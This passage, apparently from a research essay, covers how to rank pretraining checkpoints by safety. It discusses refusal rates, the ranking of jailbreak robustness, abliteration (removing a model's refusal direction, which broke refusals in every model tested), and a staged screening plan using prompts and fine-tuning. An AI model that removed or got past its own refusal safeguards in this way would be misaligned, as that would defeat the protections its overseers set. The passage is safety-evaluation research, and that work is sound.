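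Wang and Heckel's version would be particularly risky for refusal. It rewards the model for giving its most common answer, which works in mathematics because that answer is often correct. With refusal, the same training would presumably turn a small difference between checkpoints into a large one, pushing a checkpoint that refuses a request in 55% of its attempts towards always refusing and one that refuses in 45% towards always complying. Wang and Heckel saw a related failure on a medical test when they skipped the labelled example, and the model ended up giving the same diagnosis, appendicitis, in 99.93% of its answers.

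Minder and colleagues came closest to a direct test by putting the same five checkpoints through several versions of tuning and testing. On the constitution questions and dilemmas, the two models with early reflections kept their lead through changes in safety data, further training and template. They also kept it after abliteration, which removes the direction in a model's internal activations most closely linked to refusing. The ranking on jailbreaks was less stable. Abliteration broke refusals in every model, and those with reflections lost the most.

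This is encouraging for rankings of values, though the lead on the dilemmas depended on matched answers in the tuning data. But all these checks began with a tuned model, so they don't show whether prompting the base model would have given the same ranking.

Researchers could test that without new pretraining, because both Tice's and Minder's teams have released their models. They could score all eleven of Tice and colleagues' checkpoints with completion prompts, with several in-context prompts, and after two SFT recipes with three seeds each. They could then report $\tau$ between each pair of probes, alongside the value from splitting the questions in half. They could also report the six checkpoints with alignment text separately, because pairs of checkpoints that are easy to rank would otherwise dominate the average.

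### An order of work for many checkpoints

Until someone runs such a test, a team with many checkpoints can still choose which ones to fine-tune by using the probes that need little compute. The example below starts with 20 checkpoints, including a baseline trained on ordinary data.

| Step | Checkpoints | What it can rule out | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tune and test the baseline several times | 1 | Differences too small for the test to detect | Variation between pretraining runs |
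| Completion prompts and several in-context prompts | 20 | Checkpoints too incoherent to score, and large differences that depend on one prompt | A poor score now but a good one after tuning |
| SFT with little safety data | 8 to 10, plus 2 rejected ones | Leads that disappear with ordinary tuning | Leads that come from a match with the recipe |
| A second SFT recipe, then a short further stage | 3 or 4 | Leads that need one recipe, and ties that later training breaks | Effects of the product's own later stages |
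| The full recipe with several seeds | 2, plus the baseline | Candidates that fail in the real pipeline | A lucky pretraining run |

The team should test the baseline first because its spread shows how large a gap between checkpoints has to be to be meaningful. If the baseline's ASR is close to zero, the team should find harder requests before testing anything else. An ASR between 20% and 60% leaves room for other checkpoints to score higher or lower.

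Prompting takes so little compute that the team can run it on every checkpoint, with and without an example refusal and with harmless requests alongside the harmful ones. The team should use the results to make a shortlist rather than pick a winner. Zeng and colleagues had to keep seven or eight of 20 models to be sure of including the best one, even though their classifier had been trained on the results of other tuned models. A new safety prompt has not been checked against such results, so keeping about half the checkpoints is a reasonable start.

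To test the screening, the team should pick one of the two rejected checkpoints at random and take the other from the bottom of the list. If either beats most of the shortlist after SFT, the prompts are not predicting that ranking for this kind of data, and the team should tune the remaining checkpoints too. In *Alignment Pretraining*, this check would have caught the model trained with misalignment text.

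For the first round of SFT, a recipe with few safety examples is better than a realistic one, which may hide the differences between checkpoints. One run per checkpoint is enough to drop those that are far behind, and the team can save extra seeds for those with similar scores. The second recipe should use answers from a different source and in a different style. If the two recipes rank different checkpoints first, a developer can choose the one that ranks first under the recipe it plans to use, unless it is releasing the weights and needs a checkpoint that does well under both.

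The short further stage can be harmless fine-tuning or preference tuning, whichever is closer to the training the model will get next. Checkpoints that tied after SFT should also go through this stage, because the OLMo branches separated only then.

The last step needs new test questions, because the team picked its finalists partly for their scores on the old ones, and some of their lead is likely to be luck. If the decision matters enough to pay for more pretraining, the team should repeat both the winner and the baseline with a new seed, since repeating only the winner would leave the baseline unchecked.
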